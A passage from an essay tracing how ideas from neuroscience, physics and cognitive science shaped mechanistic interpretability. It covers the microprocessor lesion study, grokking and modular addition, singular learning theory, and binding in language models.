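The delay probably did limited harm to circuit research. Rushing and Nanda note that finding a circuit only requires deciding which components matter, and the most important ones usually stand out even after some repair. Borderline components are easier to misjudge. Rushing and Nanda advise researchers to hold the rescaling fixed and to avoid replacing activations with zero. Avoiding zero may not suit every network, because Morcos and colleagues found that in image classifiers, replacing activations with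 their average did more damage than replacing them with zero.

### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Researchers cannot easily tell whether a method has explained a brain, because nobody knows the correct explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 microprocessor used in the Apple I. They simulated the chip, which let them record the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

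A good explanation of the chip is that it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the right part, such as an adder, and stores the result. The adder consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their analyses would lead towards this explanation.

They first disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. For another 186, disabling the transistor stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding, that are not specific to any game, so a researcher who called one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be mistaken.

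The other analyses also found patterns, many of them similar to results from real brains:

| Analysis | Result | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Transistors fell into several types according to their connections | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Tuning curves | Some transistors switched most often at a particular pixel brightness | The examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
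| Correlations | Pairs of transistors were nearly independent, but large groups were not | Very simple interactions produced this brain-like pattern |
| Regional averages | Regions of the chip had their own rhythms | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another's future | Some real influences between regions | It missed some real links and suggested a false one |
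| Reducing all the activity to six components | Some components tracked the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | The signals were real but did not explain how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording accepted that a brain is not a processor, but in many ways the chip should have been easier to understand, since it is small, has one kind of part and involves no randomness. They concluded that more data would not be enough to make the methods work.

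They also suggested that lesions would be more informative if the researcher could control exactly which instructions the chip was running, because a game uses many functions at once. Someone who already suspected that the chip contained adders could have searched for them. They also wanted methods for finding hierarchical structure or combining data from several processors, and they recommended testing methods on systems with known answers before trusting them on brains. Scheurer and colleagues later tested causal scrubbing this way.

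### Does complete access solve the problem?

The usual reply is that artificial networks are far easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, which is the first advantage Olah lists in a 2021 note. They can also read all the weights, change one activation exactly, and rerun the same input with nothing else altered.

This alone does not answer Jonas and Kording's criticism. They could already record all activity in their simulated chip and make perfectly precise lesions, but their analyses still did not adequately explain how it worked.

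A better answer is that language model researchers can control the inputs. Jonas and Kording watched the chip start up three games, but a language model researcher can write two sentences that differ in one word, then use activation patching to test which parts of the model carry that difference. This is close to the experiment Jonas and Kording wished they could run, in which one computation changes and the rest stay the same.

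Olah also likens a network's weights to a compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it (*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*). This comparison suggests a second difference between interpretability and the chip study. Jonas and Kording were trying to recover the machine, whereas interpretability researchers already know the machine, because people designed it, and are trying to recover the program. But nobody wrote the program, so there is no designer's diagram to check their answer against.

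Several problems remain even with perfect access to a network's internals. The researcher has to choose what to look for, such as neurons, directions or whole circuits. An exact intervention can make other components compensate or push the network into a state it wouldn't normally reach. A component can also matter for a task without being specialised for it, as the "Donkey Kong transistor" shows.

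### From single cells to populations

Neuroscientists have shifted their focus from single cells to populations of cells. In the 1960s and 1970s, some proposed that single cells represent whole objects, and in 1972 Charles Gross and colleagues described how neurons respond in a part of the monkey's visual system where others later studied face cells. In 1986, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues showed that a population of neurons represents the direction of an arm movement. Each cell responds to a wide range of directions, but a weighted combination of many cells' responses gives the direction precisely. More recent work tracks how a population's activity changes over time.

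Some of this research also dealt with artificial networks. In 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak published a way to reverse-engineer trained recurrent networks. If F is the rule that updates the network's internal state x, they looked for fixed points, where the state stops changing:

x* = F(x*)

Near a fixed point, a much simpler linear rule approximates the network's behaviour. One network that had to remember three separate yes-or-no values had a stable fixed point for each of the 2³ = 8 combinations. This analysis explained a neural network's mechanism seven years before the term "mechanistic interpretability" appeared. Like the extraction of state machines in the 1990s, the method does not transfer directly to transformers.

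The idea of a manifold transfers from neuroscience to artificial neural networks. A manifold is a curve or surface, possibly bent, that activity stays on even though the surrounding space has many more dimensions. For example, a network can represent the days of the week on a circle, with Monday as day 0 and day k at the angle 2πk/7. Moving forward n days then means turning by 2πn/7, so moving three days forward from Friday, at 8π/7, reaches 2π, which is Monday again. A single straight direction cannot represent this cycle well, because it would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends.

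In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found circles like this for days and months in language models, and showed that changing the position on the circle affected the models' calendar arithmetic. Their discovery that language models compute with these circles was new, although the concept of a manifold was old, and Tim Davidson complained the same year that mechanistic interpretability was rediscovering it.

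By 2025, Anthropic's researchers were drawing the comparison with neuroscience themselves. Wes Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. The model represents this count along a curve. Each sparse feature covers one stretch of the curve, and the researchers compared these features to place cells, neurons that respond when an animal is in a particular location. Someone who looked only at a list of the features might never realise that they formed one curve.

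The curve may also be more reliable than the features. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders from different random starting points. Individual features varied from run to run, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible.

Interpretability research now also offers ideas to neuroscience. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, note that adding one direction to a model's activations for "good" produces its opposite, "bad", and adding another produces the Spanish "bueno". They suggest testing whether similar arithmetic works on recordings of human brain activity. They also compare the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that Anthropic found in Claude with human "concept cells", which respond to a particular person or landmark.

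### Have proposals for better inference changed practice?

In 2024 Zhonghao He and colleagues argued that neuroscientists and interpretability researchers share the challenge of explaining how many small parts produce complex behaviour. They proposed studying networks at several levels, from behaviour through algorithms to physical implementation, with different tools for each. They took this scheme from the vision scientist David Marr. On this view, a list of important attention heads is incomplete until researchers connect it to an algorithm and to the model's behaviour.

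Hu and colleagues' 2026 proposal is more concerned with what a given experiment entitles a researcher to conclude. It starts from the premise that every result depends partly on how the researcher measured it, and adds five principles:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons or circuits, as a hypothesis that could be wrong.
2. Separate information that is present from information that the network uses.
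3. Separate showing that a component matters from showing what it does.
4. Work out how the components depend on one another.
5. Check what stays the same across models and conditions, then reconsider the original choice of what to study.

Their example for the fourth principle comes from mice that had to remember which movement to make. When Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, activity there was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced the area in both halves, activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. This suggests that either half could hold the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one half would not have shown where the recovery came from, and disabling attention heads only one at a time can likewise miss how they compensate for each other.

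Circuit studies of language models support the fifth principle. They have found that an algorithm can stay much the same during training while the heads that carry it out change. An explanation that named only the heads would soon be out of date, but a description of the algorithm would still hold.

It is too early to say whether Hu's principles will change anyone's work, and there is little sign that the earlier proposals did. Hu and colleagues cite a similar 2024 framework by Martina Vilas and colleagues, but write that a general logic for moving from results to claims about mechanisms is still missing. They have an interest in saying so, since they are offering such a logic. Still, their reference list omits He's proposal, which covers much of the same ground.

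Interpretability researchers intervene more than they used to, and they know more about how ablations go wrong. Judging by the written record, those changes came mainly from work on artificial neural networks, including causal mediation, causal scrubbing and the studies of self-repair. Narrow advice may also be easier to adopt than a framework. A researcher can change a few lines of code to hold the rescaling fixed, as Rushing and Nanda suggest, but testing whether neurons were the right thing to study could mean restarting the project.

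## Which ideas from physics were taken up?

Physicists who study neural networks usually want to explain training, and especially why a network's behaviour sometimes changes suddenly during it. Most of the methods that interpretability researchers share with neuroscientists instead apply to a trained network. The core interpretability community took up some of the physicists' ideas within months, but several older results from physics have had much less effect on its work.

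### An effective theory of grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking, the delayed jump from memorising to generalising, in small transformers that they trained on arithmetic.

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni et al., 2022) explained grokking with an effective theory, the physicists' term for a simplified description that leaves out most of the underlying detail. All six researchers, including Max Tegmark, worked in MIT's physics department. They built a toy network that gives each number a trainable vector, adds the vectors for the two inputs, and passes the sum to a decoder that outputs the answer.

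Suppose the training examples include 6 + 8 = 14 but not 5 + 9. If the vectors for these numbers satisfy E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same input for both sums and gets the new one right. The four vectors then form a parallelogram. If the vectors for all the numbers are evenly spaced along a line, every such equation holds and the network can generalise perfectly.

Liu and colleagues therefore ignored the decoder and treated training as if it minimised

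ℓ = average of ‖Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ‖² / Σₖ ‖Eₖ‖²

where the average covers pairs of training examples with the same answer, i + j = m + n. For the numbers 0 to 9 there are 55 different sums. The theory predicted that with fewer than about 40% of them, the training examples would usually leave the arrangement of the vectors undetermined, and the network would not generalise. Above that threshold, more data would make generalisation faster. Real networks changed at about the same threshold, though the theory matched the number of training steps only roughly.

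They also drew phase diagrams, like those that show when water is ice, liquid or steam. The axes were training settings such as the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights).

| Phase | Learns the training examples | Gets new examples right |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Within 1,000 steps of learning the training examples |
| Grokking | Yes | Later than that |
| Memorisation | Yes | No |
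| Confusion | No | No |

Grokking occurred at settings between those that led to comprehension and those that led to memorisation, which suggested that badly chosen settings cause it. In a transformer, a high rate of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, eliminated grokking.

### Reverse engineering modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, started from the trained network instead. Their one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113, which wraps around like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it began to generalise after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through that data.

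They worked out its algorithm from the weights and activations. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, using several frequencies wₖ = 2πk/113:

1. It represents a and b by the sines and cosines of wₖa and wₖb.
2. It combines them with school trigonometry, for example cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb).
3. It scores each possible answer c by adding up cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) over the frequencies.

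Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. One frequency would not be enough in practice, because with k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 would score 0.998 (14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn). The network used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse, while keeping only those five reduced its loss by 70%. This is stronger evidence than the circular pattern alone, which might have played no part in the computation.

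Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could track its development by removing the five frequencies throughout training and measuring how much performance on the training examples suffered. The network memorised the training examples until about epoch 1,400. From then until epoch 9,400 it gradually came to depend on the circuit, although its performance on new examples hardly changed. That performance improved suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

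The two explanations answer different questions. Liu and colleagues could say how much data a toy network needs and which settings delay generalisation. But they had built addition into that network, so it could not show how a transformer learns to add. Nanda and colleagues found how one transformer does it. However, they had to know the finished algorithm before they could measure progress towards it, and they could not predict when the transformer would suddenly generalise.

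Each group cited the other. The physicists credited a 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum, by Nanda and Tom Lieberum, with describing the circuit. Nanda and colleagues cited the phase diagrams, noted that their results on weight decay resembled those from the physicists' toy models, and thanked Eric Michaud, one of the physicists, for feedback or correspondence. Neither group's main method depended on the other's, so they were working in parallel and in good contact more than borrowing from each other. Still, the physicists cited the forum post the year it appeared, when many NLP researchers did not know the forum community existed.

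Modular addition has since become a standard test problem. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) calls it canonical and gives a mathematical account of how the circular features emerge from random starting weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that other training settings can produce mechanisms qualitatively different from Nanda's circuit.

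### Why flatter solutions can win

Singular learning theory comes from statistics and algebraic geometry, though it shares the idea of free energy with physics. Sumio Watanabe developed it in Japan and set it out in a 2009 book. Classical statistics usually assumes that different parameters give different predictions. Neural networks break this assumption. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. Watanabe called such models singular.

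The theory is Bayesian, so it doesn't follow one network through training. It asks how probable each region of possible weights is, given n examples. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of its share of the probability, up to a constant, so a region with lower free energy is more probable. For large n,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the loss per example at the best point in the region and log is the natural logarithm. The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as the standard rises. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. In the simplest case, as ε becomes small,

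V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

Two networks with a single weight w show what this means:

| Loss | Weights within ε of the minimum | V(ε) | λ | V when ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | From −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2) | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 0.02 |
| w⁴ | From −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0.2 |

The second minimum is flatter, so more weights near it are almost as good. If both minima have the same L and there are 10,000 examples, the second has a free energy that is lower by ¼ log 10,000, or about 2.3, which makes the second minimum about ten times as probable.

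A flatter solution can be more probable than a slightly more accurate one. Suppose the flatter solution's loss is higher by 0.001 and its λ is lower by ¼. It has the lower free energy until 0.001n exceeds ¼ log n, at about 1,900 examples. After that the more accurate solution is more probable, and the change can be abrupt because the probability depends exponentially on both terms. Physicists call this kind of switch a phase transition.

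"Flatter" has a special meaning here because λ does not measure curvature, as Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. A loss of 100w² rises much more steeply than w², but its λ is still ½, because the factor of 100 changes V only by a constant factor.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) soon applied the theory to a toy model that the core interpretability community already knew. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* calculates λ for different arrangements of six features in two dimensions. A pentagon has a λ of 7 and a loss of 0.0687, while a hexagon has a λ of 8.5 and a loss of 0.0482. The formula therefore favours the pentagon when data are scarce and the hexagon when data are plentiful.

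### Finding stages of training

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model, so Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed a way to estimate it around one particular set of weights. They sample many slightly different sets nearby and compute

estimated λ = (n / log n) × (average loss of the samples − loss of the original weights)

If small changes barely raise the loss, the estimate is low.

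Hoogland and colleagues used this to divide training into stages. Three of the six, including Jesse Hoogland, worked wholly or partly at Timaeus, an AI safety non-profit, and another, Daniel Murfet, was then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. The team trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters and no neuron layers, the same design that Elhage and colleagues had used to study induction heads. They marked a boundary between stages wherever the estimate of λ briefly levelled off, then looked for matching changes in the model.

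| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned to predict the next token from the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It began to use positions and learned common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that look at the previous token developed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model became better at using earlier text |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

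The researchers could estimate λ without knowing the model's mechanism, whereas Nanda's measures required a complete account of the algorithm. But the estimate could show only that something had changed, so they identified the induction circuit using separate measures of attention, based on what Olsson and colleagues had already found. Other training runs went through similar stages. Hoogland and colleagues also studied a model with about 50,000 parameters that learned linear regression, and most of its stages matched changes in structure or behaviour too.

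The evidence is still correlational. The researchers had several measures to choose from when they looked for matching changes, which made a match easier to find. They say future work should test whether changes in λ and changes in structure are causally linked. The theory defines λ only at a minimum of the loss, which a network has usually not reached in the middle of training. λ also fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, which means the model was becoming simpler, whereas the phase transitions that inspired the work involve rising λ. The researchers call a full account of the falls an open problem.

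### What critics said about singular learning theory

Besides using the theory to find stages, some supporters hoped it would explain why neural networks generalise so well. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, objected that λ measures simplicity only relative to how a particular model uses its parameters. He described a model that learns polynomials, in which a curve that looks less plausible to a person can have a lower λ than one that looks more plausible. Concluding that real networks prefer functions we would find simple requires further facts about how their weights map to functions.

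In the comments on his post, a defender of the theory thought it came close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all. But the defender conceded that the theory gave no deep reason why neural networks actually do so on natural data, that readers of introductory posts might think it did, and that the criticism of those posts was fair. Both sides agreed that the theory would probably be useful for understanding phase transitions.

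Others questioned the approximation itself. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that the formula is exact in the limit of infinite data, but argues that its error can be enormous for models with very many parameters and realistic amounts of data. In addition, networks learn by gradient descent, which does not necessarily find the weights that Bayesian probability favours. A commenter on Skalse's post thought many people underestimated this difference.

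*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* suggests a table for singular learning theory (SLT) that compares "what we want" with "what SLT currently says". Foré thought the gap between the two would then surprise fewer people.

The mathematics also remains incomplete, even for small networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds on λ for cases that an earlier exact formula does not cover. It also cites Lau's estimator and its use on attention heads, so the safety researchers' work has reached mathematicians who study Watanabe's theory.

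### Older results from statistical physics

Statistical physics predicts the average behaviour of systems with many interacting parts, such as the molecules of a gas. Physicists have applied it to neural networks since John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which 14 researchers published in April 2026, draws on this tradition and compares it with interpretability.

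One main example is the deep linear network, in which every layer only multiplies by a matrix. Two such layers compute W₂W₁x, which a single matrix could also compute, but training is more complicated because each layer's updates depend on the other layer. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues found exact solutions for how these networks learn, under simplifying assumptions about the data and the starting weights. Under those assumptions, the network learns each pattern in the data separately.

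For one pattern, let s be its strength in the data and let a be the product of one weight from each layer. If the two weights start equal, training with very small steps gives

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Learning is slow at first because a, the strength learned so far, is small. It then speeds up, and stops as a approaches s, the pattern's full strength. Suppose a starts at 0.001. A pattern of strength 2 is half learned at time 1.9, and a pattern of strength 1 at about 3.5. When the first is half learned, the network has learned only about 4% of the second. The network therefore learns in stages even though the data and training method stay the same.

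Hoogland and colleagues cite research on linear networks as a case where theory already explains stages of learning, and hope that λ could help extend that theory to transformers. But linear networks only become more complex as they learn, so they cannot explain the periods when λ falls. They also can't implement an induction head or the modular addition circuit, both of which require non-linear steps. Circuit researchers have made little use of linear networks, but given these limits it is hard to call that neglect.

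Physicists also simplify networks by taking their width to infinity. Depending on how the researcher scales the network's output, the weights either move so little that the network learns no new features or reorganise around features in the data. The April 2026 paper reproduces this contrast in a 200-neuron network trained to imitate a three-neuron one. With a small output scale, its neurons line up with the three, and with a large one they barely move, although the loss still falls. Only learning that reorganises the weights can explain where the features that interpretability researchers study come from.

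Renormalisation describes which details of a system still matter at larger and larger scales. Suppose neighbours in a long chain of tiny magnets have a correlation of 0.5. If every second magnet is ignored, the remaining neighbours have a correlation of 0.5² = 0.25, and after another round 0.0625. Any starting value below 1 shrinks towards zero, so chains with different starting values look alike on a large scale.

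In a 2022 book, Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin applied a related method to wide networks, following the statistics of their activations from layer to layer. The April paper uses renormalisation more loosely, as an analogy for how different architectures can learn similar representations. To apply renormalisation to a trained transformer, researchers would first have to define what zooming out means, because features have no obvious positions in space.

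### What could each side give the other?

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* calls mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science", which relies more on human judgment than on simple mathematical laws. The paper describes this as natural, because meaning is hard to express in mathematics. For example, nobody can write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats using the pixels of a photograph.

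Learning mechanics is a proposed theory of training. Its proponents compare it to physics and interpretability to biology. The theory could help establish when interpretability's assumptions hold, for example that features are directions in activation space, or that only a small part of a network matters for each input. It could also explain why particular circuits form. Interpretability could supply phenomena for the theory to explain, as it has already done with induction heads and modular addition. It has also found cases where the structure of the data clearly shapes what a network learns, whereas classical theory often used very simple artificial data.

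Michaud and his coauthors want more people to work on their kind of theory, so they have some motive to conclude that interpretability lacks mathematics. But their description fits much of the field, and they are equally open about the limits of their own approach, accepting that a precise theory of training would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. Michaud, a physicist who worked with Liu on the effective theory of grokking, is now helping to plan the collaboration.

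### Why did some ideas spread faster than others?

People who changed fields seem to have helped bring in ideas from physics. Murfet had worked on algebraic geometry and some mathematical physics, and according to MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus. The core community was also receptive to ideas from physics. As Liu and colleagues note, Olsson and colleagues compared their study of induction heads to statistical physics because the study connected small mechanisms to the behaviour of a whole model.

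Forums helped newcomers learn the ideas. Someone who wrote an early introduction to singular learning theory (SLT) for LessWrong later recalled that at the time "basically nobody knew anything about SLT". Meetings soon followed, and *Announcing Timaeus* lists a conference in Berkeley in June and July 2023, then events in Amsterdam, Melbourne and Oxford by November. Supporters also addressed safety researchers directly. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compared the need for theory to the need for a scientific understanding of steam engines, which helped prevent disasters.

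Safety funding kept the work going, but it explains less well how the work began. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records $1,557,000 in grants from January 2025, about 18 months after the Berkeley conference, though at least one co-author of the 2024 study had an earlier grant. Funders also support work that draws on fields other than physics. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports new grants for alignment projects that draw on game theory and statistics.

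Shared toy models may have mattered more. Physicists are used to studying the simplest system that still shows an effect, and the core community had already built several. Both groups could study modular addition, superposition in tiny networks and two-layer transformers, and check their answers against each other's. Linguists and neuroscientists would often have needed larger models or different kinds of data before they could apply their knowledge.

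Physicists had been moving into machine learning for decades, and linear networks are about as simple as a toy model can be, but these advantages did not guarantee success. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has headings for developmental interpretability, progress measures and the local learning coefficient, but none for statistical physics or renormalisation. Headings are a rough measure, but the missing ones are consistent with the April paper's call for deeper engagement with theory.

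One difference is that researchers can compute λ for a transformer at any point in training. That can't be the whole explanation, because physicists and theorists have found other quantities that are easy to measure. When a network trains by gradient descent on all its data at once, with learning rate η, the steepest curvature of its loss typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. This rule holds for several architectures, but it has no heading in the survey either, perhaps because nobody has yet shown how it affects the features a network learns.

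## What came from cognitive science and philosophy?

Physicists mostly offered theories of how networks learn. Cognitive scientists and philosophers had spent longer thinking about what a full explanation of a complex system should contain. Cognitive scientists had also worked out how a network could represent structured information, such as who did what to whom, decades before anyone looked for such representations in a language model.

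### Marr's three levels

In the 1970s David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed explaining information-processing systems at three levels. The network that learned to add modulo 113 illustrates each level.

| Level | Question | Answer for modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why? | The remainder of a + b after division by 113, because training rewarded that answer |
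| Algorithmic | By what steps? | Turn a and b into angles, combine them, and score every possible answer |
| Implementation | In what hardware? | The weights, attention heads and neurons of a one-layer transformer |

An answer at one level doesn't determine the answers at the others. A system could get 7 from 100 + 20 modulo 113 by subtracting 113 from 120, by adding angles, or by looking up a stored answer. Nanda's transformer switched from looking up stored answers to adding angles during training, and someone who checked only its answers to the training examples would not have noticed.

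Circuit researchers usually start at the implementation level. They take a network apart, disturb the pieces to see what each does, and work upward to explain some behaviour. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that neuroscientists have already tried this approach and been disappointed. Supporters of large brain-mapping projects expected a detailed map of neural connections to lead to explanations of thought, but it mostly didn't, partly because a neural circuit rarely corresponds to a single function. The researchers also still had to choose which parts to record and which behaviours to test, and such choices are hard to check when they aren't stated.

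Vilas and colleagues also complain that many interpretability studies find a component that affects the output and stop there. They cite a study of factual recall by Peter Hase and colleagues, which found that knowing which layers carry a fact did not reliably show where to edit it. A step-by-step account of recall might have led to better predictions about editing.

They illustrate their own method with the same task:

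1. **Define the ability.** Given a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", the system returns the matching attribute, "Paris".
2. **Propose an algorithm.** Suppose "France" adds 2 points each to "Paris" and "Lyon", and "capital" adds 2 points each to "Paris" and "Tokyo". "Paris" wins with 4.
3. **Name the basic operations.** Vilas and colleagues add this level between Marr's algorithm and implementation. Their candidate here is a memory made of paired vectors, in which one vector detects "France" and its partner adds the points.
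4. **Find the components.** Layers of neurons can implement such a memory, and so can attention layers.

A result at any level can force changes at the others. For instance, if no component could store such pairs, the proposed algorithm would have to change. Vilas and colleagues also want severe tests, which a false explanation would probably fail. They suggest asking how likely a method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent, and checking whether an explanation holds for other kinds of fact and other models.

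They reinterpreted existing studies and ran no new experiments. Their scheme suits modular addition because researchers chose the task and could write down the function in advance, which nobody can do for most of what a language model does. They also acknowledge that some circuit studies, including the one on "Mary" and "John", already connect an algorithm to components. Their criticism applies best to studies that locate something in a model without connecting it to an algorithm.

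### What early researchers found in small networks

Connectionists, the cognitive scientists who modelled thought with neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, also studied the networks' internal workings. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams trained a small network on two family trees of 12 people each, one English and one Italian. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "aunt", and had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input gave no hint of who belonged to which family. The first layer's weights showed that the network had nevertheless learned to represent nationality, generation and branch of the family.

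Jeffrey Elman trained recurrent networks to predict the next word of simple artificial sentences. In 1990 he grouped the words by the internal activity they produced and found that nouns had separated from verbs, and living things from objects. The next year he plotted how the internal state changed during a sentence. The state followed different paths after singular and plural subjects until the network reached the verb.

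Hinton's team read weights, as circuit researchers do, and Elman followed directions in activation space. Both analyses were observational, so they did not show that changing one of these representations would change the network's answer. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, suggests that the field's history arguably begins with the 1986 paper. He calls the usual starting point, the deep networks of about 2012, understandable but somewhat arbitrary. However, no documented route connects these two analyses to the first circuits research, and similar aims are not evidence of borrowing.

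### Keeping track of what belongs to what

A system that sees a green square and a blue circle has to represent which colour goes with which shape. Psychologists call this the binding problem. Adding up one vector for each of the four properties doesn't solve it, because a blue square and a green circle give the same total. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that connectionist networks could not properly explain how people combine ideas into structured thoughts.

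Paul Smolensky's tensor products, which he set out fully in 1990, were one answer. He distinguished roles, which are positions in a structure, from fillers, which occupy them. In this example the shapes can be the roles and the colours the fillers. Take these vectors:

green = (1, 0), blue = (0, 1), square = (0.6, 0.8), circle = (0.8, −0.6)

Binding green to square means multiplying each number in "green" by each number in "square", which gives a matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0). Binding blue to circle gives the rows (0, 0) and (0.8, −0.6). The sum of the two matrices represents the whole scene.

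| Scene | Sum of the four vectors | Rows of the tensor product | Multiplied by "square" | Multiplied by "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green square, blue circle | (2.4, 1.2) | (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) | (1, 0), green | (0, 1), blue |
| Blue square, green circle | (2.4, 1.2) | (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1), blue | (1, 0), green |

Unlike the simple sum, the matrix distinguishes the scenes. Multiplying it by a role vector recovers the filler, a step called unbinding. The role vectors themselves can be used for unbinding here because they are perpendicular and have length 1. More generally, as *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) explains, unbinding is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The drawback is size, since fillers and roles with 100 dimensions each need a matrix of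 10,000 numbers.

### How language models do it

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts, such as one that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model tags Alice and France with one binding ID and Bob and Thailand with another. When someone asks about Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's tag. If the tags are vectors that the model simply adds, the activation for an item e in pair k is

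activation = f(e) + b(k)

where f(e) represents the item and b(k) the tag. Names and countries each have their own version of f and b.

They estimated the difference between the two tags from 500 samples, then used it to swap the countries' tags. In LLaMA-30B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now paired Alice with Thailand. When they also swapped the names' tags, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Tags from some other tasks, including one about coloured shapes, also worked, though one question-answering task used a different mechanism.

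Feng and Steinhardt cite Fodor and Pylyshyn, and the psychologist Anne Treisman on binding in human vision, but not Smolensky. They borrowed the problem from cognitive science and their experimental method from causal mediation analysis. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each word, and binding IDs can link two of these vectors with a matching tag. A tensor product has to use multiplication because it packs all the pairs into one representation, so binding IDs are not a rediscovery of tensor products.

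Later work made the picture more complicated. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that the order in which items appear also affects binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, then separated three ways a model could find an answer. Their example uses two lists:

- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
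- **Altered:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the altered text into the model's run on the original text. The model's new answer depends on the information in that vector.

| Information in the copied vector | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The position of the right pair, which is second | Jam |
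| The name in the question, Ann | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer, pie | Pie |

"Pie" could also mean that the vector already held the finished answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested that possibility separately. Across nine models, they found a mixture of all three mechanisms. In one test, a model with 2 billion parameters read lists of 20 groups, each with three linked items instead of two. Position controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. A causal model that combined the mechanisms matched the language model's predictions with 95% agreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite Smolensky as background, but their experiment relied on interchange interventions.

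### Experiments that used Smolensky's theory

*RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) tested the theory directly by fitting tensor products to recurrent networks, five years before the work on binding IDs. It also tried simpler ways of binding, and multiplying only the matching entries of the two vectors worked about as well once the vectors had 60 dimensions instead of 20. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that a network uses full tensor products.

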